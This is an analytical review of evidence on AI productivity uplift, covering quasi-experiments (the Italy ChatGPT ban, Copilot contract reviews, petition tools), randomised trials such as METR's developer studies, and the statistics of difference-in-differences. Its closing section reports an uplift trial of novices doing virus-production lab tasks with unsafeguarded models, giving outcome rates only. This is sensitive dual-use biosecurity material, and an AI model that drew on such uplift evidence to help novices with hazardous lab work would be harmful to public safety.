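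The prediction model ranked a random adopter above a random non-adopter between 83% and 91% of the time. He and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model works well. It also means that adopters were quite different from typical projects before they adopted, so the results depend heavily on the matching.

Lines of code added rose by an average of 29%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 58%. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but the average increase over the whole period was 2.6% and not statistically significant.

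He and colleagues suggest that output jumped and then declined because developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less, and because the code became harder to maintain. But a team that adopted Cursor at the start of a burst of work would show the same pattern even if the tool did nothing. Matching on past activity doesn't account for what a team plans to do next month. Output stayed higher in months when developers edited their Cursor settings, but those may just have been busy months.

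Other changes lasted longer. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%. A temporary burst of work could also leave a more complex project behind, although the analysis controls for the number of lines of code.

He and colleagues acknowledge that developers' expertise or team practices could affect both adoption and later results, and that perfect matching is generally impossible in this setting. They also don't know how much each project used Cursor, because a settings file shows only that somebody set it up. They therefore interpret the results as the effects of access to Cursor.

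The study measures whole projects and gives no separate estimates for experienced and inexperienced developers, so a rise in a project's output could come entirely from an expert who used Cursor.

### A company target to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a mid-sized software company where developers chose when to adopt AI. But in June 2025, the chief technology officer publicly set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Its estimates use the 564 who were active for at least three months, including 113 who never adopted AI according to the tool logs.

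Output per active developer rose from 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, by nearly two standard deviations, so the study compares each developer with their own past. The estimated effect of adoption depends heavily on how the analysis handles the company-wide rise:

| Method | Estimated increase in monthly code changes |
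|---|---|
| One company-wide change after the target | 42% |
| A constant for each calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 18% (not statistically significant) |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 14% (significant only at the 10% level) |

The two lowest estimates compare adopters only with people who had not adopted, whose output also rose steeply in early 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* argues that these estimates understate an effect that grows with use, but a growing effect does not by itself bias the estimators. The estimates would be too low if AI also caused the rise among non-adopters, which is possible because 36 of the 113 non-adopters had submitted a code change labelled as AI-made. If something else caused the rise, the two lowest estimates are probably closer to the truth than the higher ones.

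The pre-trend test found no significant difference before adoption (p = 0.28). On the study's logarithmic scale, the earlier estimates ranged from −0.01 to 0.12, so the gap between the groups could have changed by as much as 0.13 from one month to the next. The estimate one month after the month of adoption was 0.24. Two more changes of that size could account for the whole 0.24, so the test provides only modest reassurance.

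In a simpler analysis of adopters alone, output was about 16% lower two months before adoption than one month before. Developers may have adopted AI as they were getting busier. The earlier month may also have been slow across the company, since the difference disappears when the analysis includes non-adopters and a constant for each calendar month.

The target could also have changed how people worked. Non-adopters faced the same target, so any response shared by both groups would cancel out in the comparison. But the keenest developers may have started using AI and working harder in the same month, which is the study's main alternative explanation. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median code change grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days account for up to about a third of the initial jump in output.

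The heaviest users' output roughly tripled, while light users' output did not rise. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do, so AI may not explain all of this difference. The study concludes that adopting AI and continuing to use it raises output, but that the size of the effect is uncertain without random assignment. It suggests treating its estimates as an upper bound on the typical effect, because the company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

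This study does not isolate novices either, because it groups developers by job grade, and somebody in the lowest grade may have years of programming experience. It estimates gains of 27% for the lowest grade, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the grade above them. The differences between engineering grades were not statistically significant. These figures come from the method that gave 42% overall, so adding a constant for each month would probably lower them. The largest estimate was 86%, for managers, who were not beginners, though many had been writing little code and may have been out of practice.

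## When an outside event changes access

In the Cursor projects, and at the company with the output target, people chose when to start using AI, and their reasons may also have affected their output. A ban, an outage, a regional launch or a contract date can change access regardless of how any one person's work is going. In 2023, for example, programmers in Italy lost access to ChatGPT because of a privacy dispute that had nothing to do with their workloads.

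This removes the most obvious source of bias, but every kind of event leaves something to assume.

| Event | Why the timing may be unrelated to performance | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A regulator acts for reasons of its own | Something else changes in that country in the same week, or people get round the ban |
| Outage | A crash hits whoever happens to be working | The work done during outages differs from other work |
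| Regional launch | A company chooses countries, not individual users | The regions were already heading in different directions |
| Contract date | The parties set it before the tool existed | The same meeting leads to other purchases or a new budget |

These events also tend to affect a whole country or office at once. A dataset of many thousands of people may therefore contain only one affected place, and an unusual week there can look like an effect of the tool.

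### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study 36,358 users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. They stopped there because the next day was Good Friday.

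Users counted as less experienced if they had opened their GitHub account in 2017 or later, as about half the sample had. Some of them had therefore been programming in public for six years, and few were actual beginners.

The table shows how the ban changed three daily measures, with each group's average in brackets. An issue is a logged problem or task, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.

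| Outcome | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of producing any output | +1.9 points (23.4%) | −0.8 points (22.9%) |
| Chance of closing an issue | −0.2 points (0.9%) | −0.8 points (2.0%) |
| Share of closed pull requests that were accepted | +1.2 points (2.6%) | −0.3 points (4.7%) |

Without ChatGPT, less experienced users seem to have produced more output and had more pull requests accepted, while more experienced users closed fewer issues. The rise in accepted pull requests is clearly significant, but the other two changes are significant only at the 10% level. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave faulty answers that beginners could not easily spot, but acknowledge that it may simply have distracted them.

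The contrast between the groups is uncertain. The estimated effects on their output differ by 2.7 points with a standard error of about 1.5, which falls just short of conventional significance. The regression also fits separate time trends for Italy and the other countries, using only eight days of data. Without those trends, the estimated effect on more experienced users' output changes from −0.8 to +0.5 points, neither of which is statistically significant. The gain for less experienced users barely changes.

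The third measure, which the study uses for quality, also partly measures activity. Its average is 2.6% because most users have no pull request closed on a given day, and those days count as zero. The estimated effect on this measure is the same as the effect on having any pull request accepted that day. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, the measure fell significantly, by 0.7 points, among all users, so it can change without a ban.

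The answer also changed between versions of the study. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France and looked mainly at software releases. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, or about half, over the first two working days, but they found no effect after that. Readers of this first version would conclude that the ban hurt programmers, while the the second would lead them to conclude that it helped many of them. Both results can be true, because a programmer can write a lot of code without releasing anything. When the window is this short and there are so many possible outcomes, researchers should choose the main one before they see the data.

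Many people in Italy also kept some access to AI. Searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the ban. Use of hard-to-block Tor connections rose by roughly a tenth over the week. GitHub Copilot remained available during the ban.

Because some users evaded the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. That would be right if evasion only diluted the effect, but time spent finding a way round the ban also lowers output, and a programmer who switched to Copilot, a tool designed for code, may have produced more because of the switch. For programmers who switched, the estimate would reflect the difference between two AI tools. The ban's effect on less experienced users was largest on the second working day and then shrank, possibly because they had regained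 access to ChatGPT.

Utrecht University's later study, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, gives some support to the idea that experience matters in programming. It reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. In customer support, by contrast, the newest agents gained most. Both programming studies cover tools that are now well out of date.

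### Outages at the support centre

The customer-support assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. An outage might affect only agents who logged in after the crash, or only those who relied on a particular server. On 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without suggestions, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100%.

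Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these failures to test whether agents had learned anything that lasted. They compared chats during large outages with chats from before the agents had the assistant. They used chat length as the outcome because they did not know whether each chat had solved the customer's problem.

Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before access when the assistant was working, and about 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Agents who had used the assistant for a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been before getting it, but agents who had used it for three months were faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month improved quickly, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no gain during outages.

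This pattern fits lasting learning, but the sizes of the estimated effects are doubtful. Taken literally, they imply that agents worked faster during outages than when the assistant was running. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that customers may have brought different problems during them. Ordinary practice would also produce growth over three months, if the analysis did not fully remove its effect. Agents also chose whether to follow suggestions, so those who did may have been quicker learners anyway.

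### Losing a tool and never having had it

If people learn from an assistant, taking it away does not return them to where they would have been without it. Suppose a trainee would succeed 40% of the time if she had never used an assistant, and succeeds 60% of the time with one. After a term she loses it and succeeds 50% of the time. The removal costs her 10 points, but the assistant's uplift was 20. In general,

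uplift = (with the tool − after losing it) + (after losing it − never having had it)

A ban or outage reveals only the first bracket. The second is positive if people keep what they learned and negative if they have come to depend on the tool. If the trainee had stopped practising the hard parts and fell to 30% without the tool, she would lose 30 points, although the uplift was still 20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which people who followed satellite navigation learned less about their route than people who used a map.

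The Italian results therefore do not show that less experienced programmers would have been better off if ChatGPT had never existed, because they had already been able to use it for about four months. Suppose such a programmer produced something on 20% of days before ChatGPT, 23% with it and 25% after losing it. Her output rose after the ban because she had learned from ChatGPT and no longer wasted time on its mistakes. The estimated effect of the ban would be a gain of 2 points, even though ChatGPT's uplift had been 3 points.

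The difference also matters to a government thinking of withdrawing a dangerous tool. The trainee in the example, who goes from 60% to 50% after withdrawal, is still 10 points more capable than if she had never had access.

### Dividing by the change in use

An event's effect on performance averages over everyone it reaches, including people who ignore the tool and people who would have used it anyway. To estimate the use effect, a researcher can treat the event as an instrument and divide its effect on performance by its effect on use. This is the calculation from the earlier lottery example, except that difference-in-differences replaces the simple gap between winners and losers. The estimate based on each support team's start date used the same idea.

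Suppose an assistant launches in one region but not in another. The share of trainees who use it rises from 10% to 50% in the first region and from 10% to 20% in the second, where some people get access anyway. The trainees' success rate rises from 30% to 45% in the first region and from 30% to 39% in the second.

effect on use = (50 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 30 points

effect on success = (45 − 30) − (39 − 30) = 6 points

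effect of use = 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 points

To see why the division works, let D = 1 for a person who uses the tool at the second measurement and D = 0 for one who does not. Some people in the launch region would have D = 1 with or without the launch, and others would have D = 0 either way. If the launch affects performance only through use, it does nothing for either of these groups. Its whole effect comes from the people who use the tool because of the launch, whom economists call compliers. If p is their share of the launch region, then

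effect on performance = p × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | launch region, complier]

effect on use = p

and dividing the first by the second leaves the average effect on compliers. In the example they are 30% of trainees in the launch region. The ratio gives no information about the effect on enthusiasts who had the tool already or on people who never touched it.

Miyaji (2024), in *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, sets out what the calculation requires when an event reaches different groups at different dates:

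- Relevance: the event changes how many people use the tool. If it changes use by only 5 points, an error of 1 point in the effect on performance becomes an error of 20 points in the ratio.
- Exclusion: the event affects performance only through use of the tool. A launch that came with a free training course would violate this.
- Monotonicity: the event moves everyone's use in the same direction, or not at all. A ban would violate this if the publicity led some people to try ChatGPT for the first time.
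- No anticipation: people do not change their use before the event because they expect it.
- Parallel trends: without the event, use would have changed equally in both groups, and so would performance.

The parallel trends assumption concerns what would have happened without the event, not without AI. In the example, some of the 9-point improvement in the second region may come from trainees who found the assistant themselves. For the assumption to hold, the launch region would also have had to improve by 9 points without the launch, from practice and independent AI use combined.

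*Instrumented Difference-in-Differences* (2020) replaces monotonicity with other assumptions, which hold automatically if the tool has no effect on anyone. Researchers can therefore use the method to test whether the tool has any effect, even when an event leads some people to start using it and others to stop.

Miyaji also assumes no carryover, meaning that past use of the tool doesn't affect current performance. Learning breaks this assumption. Suppose a launch leads 40% of trainees to take up an assistant, and half of them have stopped using it by the time of the test. The assistant adds 10 points for current users, and former users keep 5 of those points. The launch therefore raises average success by 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 points and current use by 20 percentage points. Dividing the first by the second gives 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 points, which is more than the assistant adds for anybody. Dividing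 instead by the share who have ever used it gives 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 points, the correct average over current and former users.

Kreitmeir and Raschky could not make this division in their ban study because they had no data on who used ChatGPT, but a rough version is still a useful check. If 20% of less experienced users relied on ChatGPT for code and half of them lost it, the ban changed use by 10 percentage points. The average rise of 1.9 points in daily output would then mean a rise of 19 points among those who lost the tool. With an average rate of about 23%, ChatGPT would have been stopping these people from producing anything on almost half the days when they would otherwise have produced something. That is hard to believe, so either ChatGPT use was much more common or some of the rise had another cause.

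When an event reaches groups at different dates, the numerator and denominator of the ratio both need an estimator designed for staggered rollouts. Miyaji illustrates this with school reforms in Britain and Northern Ireland. The conventional regression gave a negative but statistically insignificant estimate of the return to extra schooling, while his method gave a positive estimate in line with other research.

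### Contract reviews and GitHub Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, published in November 2026, applies the method to 5,414 large firms that already paid to store their code on GitHub. These firms assemble their legal, security and purchasing teams for regular contract reviews with GitHub's sales staff, and would have to assemble them specially to buy a new product at another time. When GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023, a firm with a review in March could therefore adopt it more easily than one with a review in October. The study uses the review dates recorded in December 2022, before the launch, and only each firm's first review after it, because adopting Copilot might affect the dates of later ones.

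Comparing adopters with other firms would have been misleading. Firms that later adopted Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and then slowed sharply before Copilot was available. In a two-way fixed effects regression, technical hiring falls by 5% and the number of technical staff rises by 2% around the date of adoption, but both were already moving in those directions.

A year after a firm's review, its chance of having adopted Copilot was about 20 points higher than if the review had not yet happened. Technical hiring was 7.6% lower. The study's quarterly figures, measured in logarithms, give the ratio

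−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

which is a fall of about 29% in hiring among firms that had adopted Copilot because of their review. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so this estimate is compatible with no effect. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is somewhat stronger, since the monthly estimate of 7.6% is statistically significant.

The researchers tested several of the assumptions. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no detectable effect on technical hiring, which makes it less likely that firms reset their budgets at each review. Hiring of accountants did not fall after the later reviews, as it might have in a general hiring freeze. Firms also showed little sign of anticipating the reviews. Among those that had not yet adopted Copilot, about 4% did so each month until the month of the review, when the rate jumped. Firms with early reviews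 tended to be larger, because GitHub's sales staff had historically dealt with the biggest accounts early in the year, but allowing for different trends by firm size hardly changed the results.

The assumption of no carryover is harder to defend. Some firms would have adopted Copilot within the year anyway, but their review led them to adopt it earlier. They count as adopters at the end of the year either way, so they add nothing to the change in use. If Copilot's effect grows as firms get used to it, their extra months still add to the change in hiring, which makes the ratio of the two changes too large. The study acknowledges that it cannot distinguish an immediate effect from one that builds over time. The same problem would arise with novices who start early and get more practice.

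Employment is a poor guide to uplift, as the study's results for beginners show. Among firms whose reviews led them to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, with no detectable fall for experienced engineers. Copilot could have helped junior engineers most and still reduced their hiring, if it also let existing staff do work that firms would once have given to new recruits. Measuring uplift with the same design would require test results from trainees whose employers had different review dates.

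### Better petitions and no more support

The petition website Change.org added a tool in 2023 that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. After a trial period, it launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October, and in Australia eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) compared petitions from the first three countries with petitions from Australia. They estimate that people with access to the tool used it for more than half of their petitions during those eleven weeks.

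Access made the typical petition 54 words longer, from a starting length of 110, and made its vocabulary more varied and its sentences harder to read. It also made petitions more alike. Independent raters scored petitions written with access higher than those written without it, by 0.96 standard deviations for quality and 0.86 for persuasiveness.

Yet the petitions did not attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The interval excludes even a two-point gain, which would have been worthwhile because only about 35% of petitions received any comment. The share with at least ten signatures did not improve either.

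A study that measured only the raters' scores would have found a large benefit. But people write petitions to win support, and before the tool arrived, good writing had predicted that support. Corpus and colleagues suggest that AI may improve the prose without improving the substance, or that people do less to promote a petition they did not write themselves. Researchers studying novices could make the same mistake if they grade a trainee's written plan when they want to know whether she can carry it out.

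The number of people writing petitions did not change detectably, which makes it less likely that the tool brought in weaker writers and so hid a benefit to everyone else. Among people who wrote two petitions and gained access between them, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second. The odds also fell by about 18% among people who wrote two petitions without access for either, although that fall was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups is too small to attribute to the tool with any confidence.

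Petitions also compete for attention. If every writer in a country gets a better draft at once, readers may sign no more petitions in total, even if a writer who alone had the tool would have gained an advantage over the rest. Researchers cannot measure that advantage from a regional launch, because everyone in the region gets the tool. This is less of a problem when the outcome is whether a trainee completes a task, since one trainee's success does not usually make another's less likely.

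## When the tool changes and the comparison group uses AI too

Every estimate so far has allowed each person only two possible results, Y(1) with the assistant and Y(0) without it. This depends on two assumptions that are harder to defend with AI: everyone with access has the same, unchanging tool, and one person's access does not affect another's performance. Statisticians call the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption, which *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) traces to Donald Rubin's work in 1980. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, point out that several influential papers on the method, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, build this assumption into their notation without mentioning it.

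### Later cohorts get a different tool

AI companies update their models often and do not always announce it. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a public model had started refusing more requests, although its name had not changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that four new frontier models came out during the eight-week wet-lab trial.

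Suppose one cohort of trainees gets an assistant in the first quarter of the year and another gets it in the third. The assistant adds 6 points to their success rate at first, and 2 more in each later quarter as they learn to use it. At the start of the third quarter, the supplier switches to a better model that adds another 4 points. The true effects are then:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
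|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cohort | 6 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Late cohort | no access | no access | 10 | 12 |

A researcher who estimated all six effects perfectly could still misread them. The early cohort's benefit grows by 10 points over the year. The new model accounts for 4 of those points, but the researcher could attribute all 10 to learning. The late cohort gains 10 points in its first quarter of access, compared with 6 for the early cohort, and the researcher could conclude that managers gave the tool last to the people it helped most.

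Comparing the cohorts in the same quarter holds the model constant. In quarter 3 the early cohort's benefit is 4 points larger, because it has had two more quarters of practice. Comparing the cohorts in their first quarter of access holds practice constant, and the late cohort's benefit is 4 points larger because of the model. Both explanations assume that the two cohorts would benefit equally from the same tool, given the same practice. If the early cohort were better at using AI, the first comparison would overstate the effect of practice and the second would understate the effect of the model.

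To separate the new model's effect from learning, the researcher has to know when the model changed. The early cohort's benefit grows by 2 points between quarters 1 and 2, by 6 between quarters 2 and 3, and by 2 between quarters 3 and 4. If learning alone would have added 2 points each quarter, the new model accounts for the other 4 points between quarters 2 and 3. This calculation uses only the early cohort, so it doesn't depend on how managers chose the other one.

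People's skill with AI changes too. Another person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but possibly much more for the same person six months later. A cohort that gets access later, after spending those months using chatbots at home, may therefore gain more from the same tool.

If an update reaches everyone with access at once, comparing them with people without access is still fair. Paskov and colleagues note that the study then measures the effect of a changing system over a certain period, which is a valid answer to a different question. The problem is worse if people have different versions at the same time. *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020) explains that researchers can still estimate the overall effect of the current mix of versions. To estimate the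 effect of one version, they also need to account for why some people got it and others did not. For example, if the keenest trainees pay for a better model, its apparent advantage will include the effect of their keenness.

### When the comparison group finds its own AI

Suppose an employer gives some trainees an assistant and 80% of them use it. In the comparison group, 30% use a public chatbot that works equally well. Nobody used AI beforehand, and using it adds 20 points to anyone's success rate. If the groups would otherwise have improved equally, the access effect is

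0.80 × 20 − 0.30 × 20 = 16 − 6 = 10 points

AI use in the comparison group has cut the measured benefit from 16 points to 10. Dividing those 10 points by the difference in use between the groups, 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, recovers the 20-point effect of using AI.

The smaller number may still be the right one for an employer buying licences, since many of its staff will use AI anyway. Even the 20 points are measured against whatever other tools people had. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot.

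The access effect also shrinks as AI use spreads. If use in the comparison group later rises from 30% to 70%, the access effect falls from 10 points to 2, even though the assistant works as well as before. In an event study, this would look like a benefit that fades over time.

Dividing by the difference in use works here because use has the same effect on everyone. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015) shows that, with difference-in-differences, the ratio generally needs assumptions like this. The paper offers alternatives that don't need them, but these require use in the comparison group to stay constant, which is unlikely while AI is spreading.

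Picchetti (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*, works out where the errors come from. One source is people who start using AI whether or not they receive access. Suppose the 30% in the comparison group went looking for a chatbot because they had the most to gain, and it adds 30 points to their success rate. The 80% who use the employer's assistant gain only 10 points each. The estimated access effect is

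0.80 × 10 − 0.30 × 30 = 8 − 9 = −1 point

and dividing by 0.50 gives a use effect of −2 points, even though AI helped everyone who used it.

Another source of error is people who already used AI before the study began. Suppose 40% of the group that gains access already used a chatbot, as did 10% of the comparison group, and an update to that chatbot raises its users' scores by 10 points. The first group's average rises by 4 points and the second's by 1, which adds 3 points to the estimate even if the employer's assistant does nothing. Picchetti notes that leaving out everyone who used AI at the start removes this error. The remaining source of error is a failure of parallel trends. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of access removes all three errors on average.

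### AI answers in search results

People can also use AI without opening a chatbot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied computer-based biology tasks, barred its comparison group from using language models but allowed ordinary internet searches. Participants had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid the AI-written summaries shown above its usual results.

Even then, the comparison group may come across AI-generated content on ordinary websites. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, discusses studies that try to limit the comparison group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. It warns that this is difficult because so much online content now comes from AI.

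In a workplace rollout, nobody tells the people still waiting for access which search tab to use, so they may read AI summaries that the employer's logs don't record. Suppose 50% of the comparison group in the earlier example uses AI, but the records show only 30%. If the true use effect is 20 points, the access effect is (0.80 − 0.50) × 20 = 6 points. Dividing this by the recorded difference in use (0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50) gives an estimated use effect of 12 points instead of 20.

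### Help from colleagues

A trainee without the assistant may still benefit from it if a colleague shares a useful answer. Mealli and Viviens show what difference-in-differences measures in that case, provided the groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had gained access:

estimate = total effect on people with access − spillover effect on people without it

If access raises one group's success rate by 20 points and shared answers raise the other's by 5, the estimated effect is 15 points. The estimate would also be 15 if access added 10 points and the other group's rate fell by 5 because its members were discouraged. An estimate of zero could mean that the assistant does nothing or that it helps both groups equally.

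Even if nobody shares anything with the comparison group, knowing that they are missing out on AI can change how hard its members work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that they may put in less effort, which exaggerates the benefit of AI, or work harder to prove they can manage without it, which hides some of the benefit.

In a staggered rollout, spillovers can grow as more people get the tool, because those still waiting have more colleagues to ask. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) separates the effect of adopting the tool from the effect of other people's adoption on those still waiting. Applying this method to trainees would require a record of who works with whom. At the customer-support company, managers tried not to train a whole team at once, so agents with and without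 the assistant worked in the same teams. Any tips they shared with each other would have made the estimated benefit too small.

If people share help only within their own group, the estimate measures the effect of giving the whole group access. Suppose a site's success rate rises by 20 percentage points, of which 14 come from each trainee's own use of the assistant and 6 from answers that colleagues pass on. A novice working alone would gain only 14. Someone who used the site's result to assess the risk from a lone attacker would overestimate it.

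### METR's second developer study

Randomisation does not solve all these problems, as METR (2026) found in a study of experienced software developers. METR's first study, which used data from February to June 2025, had found that AI slowed such developers down. METR started the second study in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. The 57 participants, who had a median of 10 years' experience, worked on more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. They described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it.

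| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals from the second study include zero. METR considers the results an unreliable guide to the true effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the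 restriction.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. She submits only the first six. A fair draw will show a saving of 5% on those tasks, but the average over all ten is 27%. Randomising more of the tasks she submits would only make the 5% estimate more precise. The draw makes the submitted tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but it provides no information about the tasks she kept back.

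Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. This undermines the comparison between the submitted tasks as well. For example, if a short task takes 10 hours unaided and 8 with AI, and a long one takes 20 hours unaided and 12 with AI, then AI reduces the average from 15 hours to 10. But if developers abandon the long task whenever they cannot use AI, the unaided average is also 10 hours, and the measured saving is zero.

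METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers, which is reasonable given what they said about the missing tasks. It also notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing work and raised the overall speedup from about 6% to 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, so 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

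Other problems could push the results either way. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Others said that AI changed the quality of their work or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, and some chose different kinds of tasks when they had it. In a separate note on task substitution, METR (2026) explains that time savings on the tasks people did before AI might understate its value, since people shift towards work that AI does well. But measuring savings on the new mix of tasks can overstate the time saved. For example, a developer who uses AI to finish a 20-hour job in 2 hours has not saved 18 hours if she would never have attempted the job without it.

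The same thing can happen in a rollout without a lottery. Trainees who get an assistant may start attempting harder tasks, so their success rate could fall even as they become more capable. Giving everyone the same tasks avoids this, and METR lists fixed tasks among its options for future studies. It is also considering shorter experiments with better pay, and assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none. Assigning AI by developer would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers would probably refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

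METR has turned to other kinds of evidence, including a May 2026 survey that asked technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

### Recording use and versions

Paskov and colleagues, the trial guidelines and STREAM all recommend finding out who actually used AI. The guidelines suggest collecting activity logs, browser extension data or screen recordings, and defining proper use in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. STREAM suggests giving participants monitored devices and reporting any notable violations. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also proposed blocking AI websites and holding an "amnesty" after the study, when people in the comparison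 group could admit to using AI without losing pay or facing any other penalty.

Excluding the people who broke the rules, as some of the interviewees would, can create a new bias. Suppose 30% of the comparison group secretly used AI, and these people were so determined that 60% of them would have succeeded without it, compared with 40% of the others. The whole group's unaided success rate would have been 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 40 = 46%. Removing the rule-breakers lowers it to 40% and adds 6 points to the apparent uplift. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate how much AI use differed between the groups.

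To deal with changing models, Paskov and colleagues propose that AI companies guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study and label every version clearly. The trial guidelines also recommend fixing the version, and checking whether any changes that still occur affect the results. STREAM's main standard, which covers automated tests of models and not studies of people, requires reports to identify the exact versions tested. Its preliminary advice on uplift studies is to report which models participants had, whether safeguards were on, and what training and extra tools participants received. An employer is unlikely to freeze its software for a study, but it can record the date of each update.

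To limit spillovers, the guidelines recommend assigning access to whole groups that are likely to share help, such as teams or classes, instead of to individuals. In a rollout, this would mean giving the assistant to an entire site and using sites that have little contact with it as the comparison group. People at the comparison sites could still use public chatbots.

It also costs precision, because trainees at the same site tend to have good and bad months together. With 20 trainees at each of ten sites and a correlation of 0.1 between the scores of trainees at the same site, the 200 trainees provide about as much information as

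200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 69

independent ones. An analysis that treated them as 200 separate people would make the margin of error too small. With only ten sites, one unusual site could also change the result considerably.

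## What has been measured in laboratories

The rollouts described so far took place in offices and on software platforms, and there appears to be no public quasi-experiment on novices in hazardous laboratories. The main evidence is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, a ten-person pilot, and some associations between how much people used AI and how well they did. Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices with newer models, so all these results concern AI that was well out of date by December 2026.

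### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices. Novices had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so not all were new to the subject.

Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Their only laboratory training was in safety, and they received goals for each task but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples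 did not know who was in which group.

The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus and other materials that do not cause disease. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
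|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

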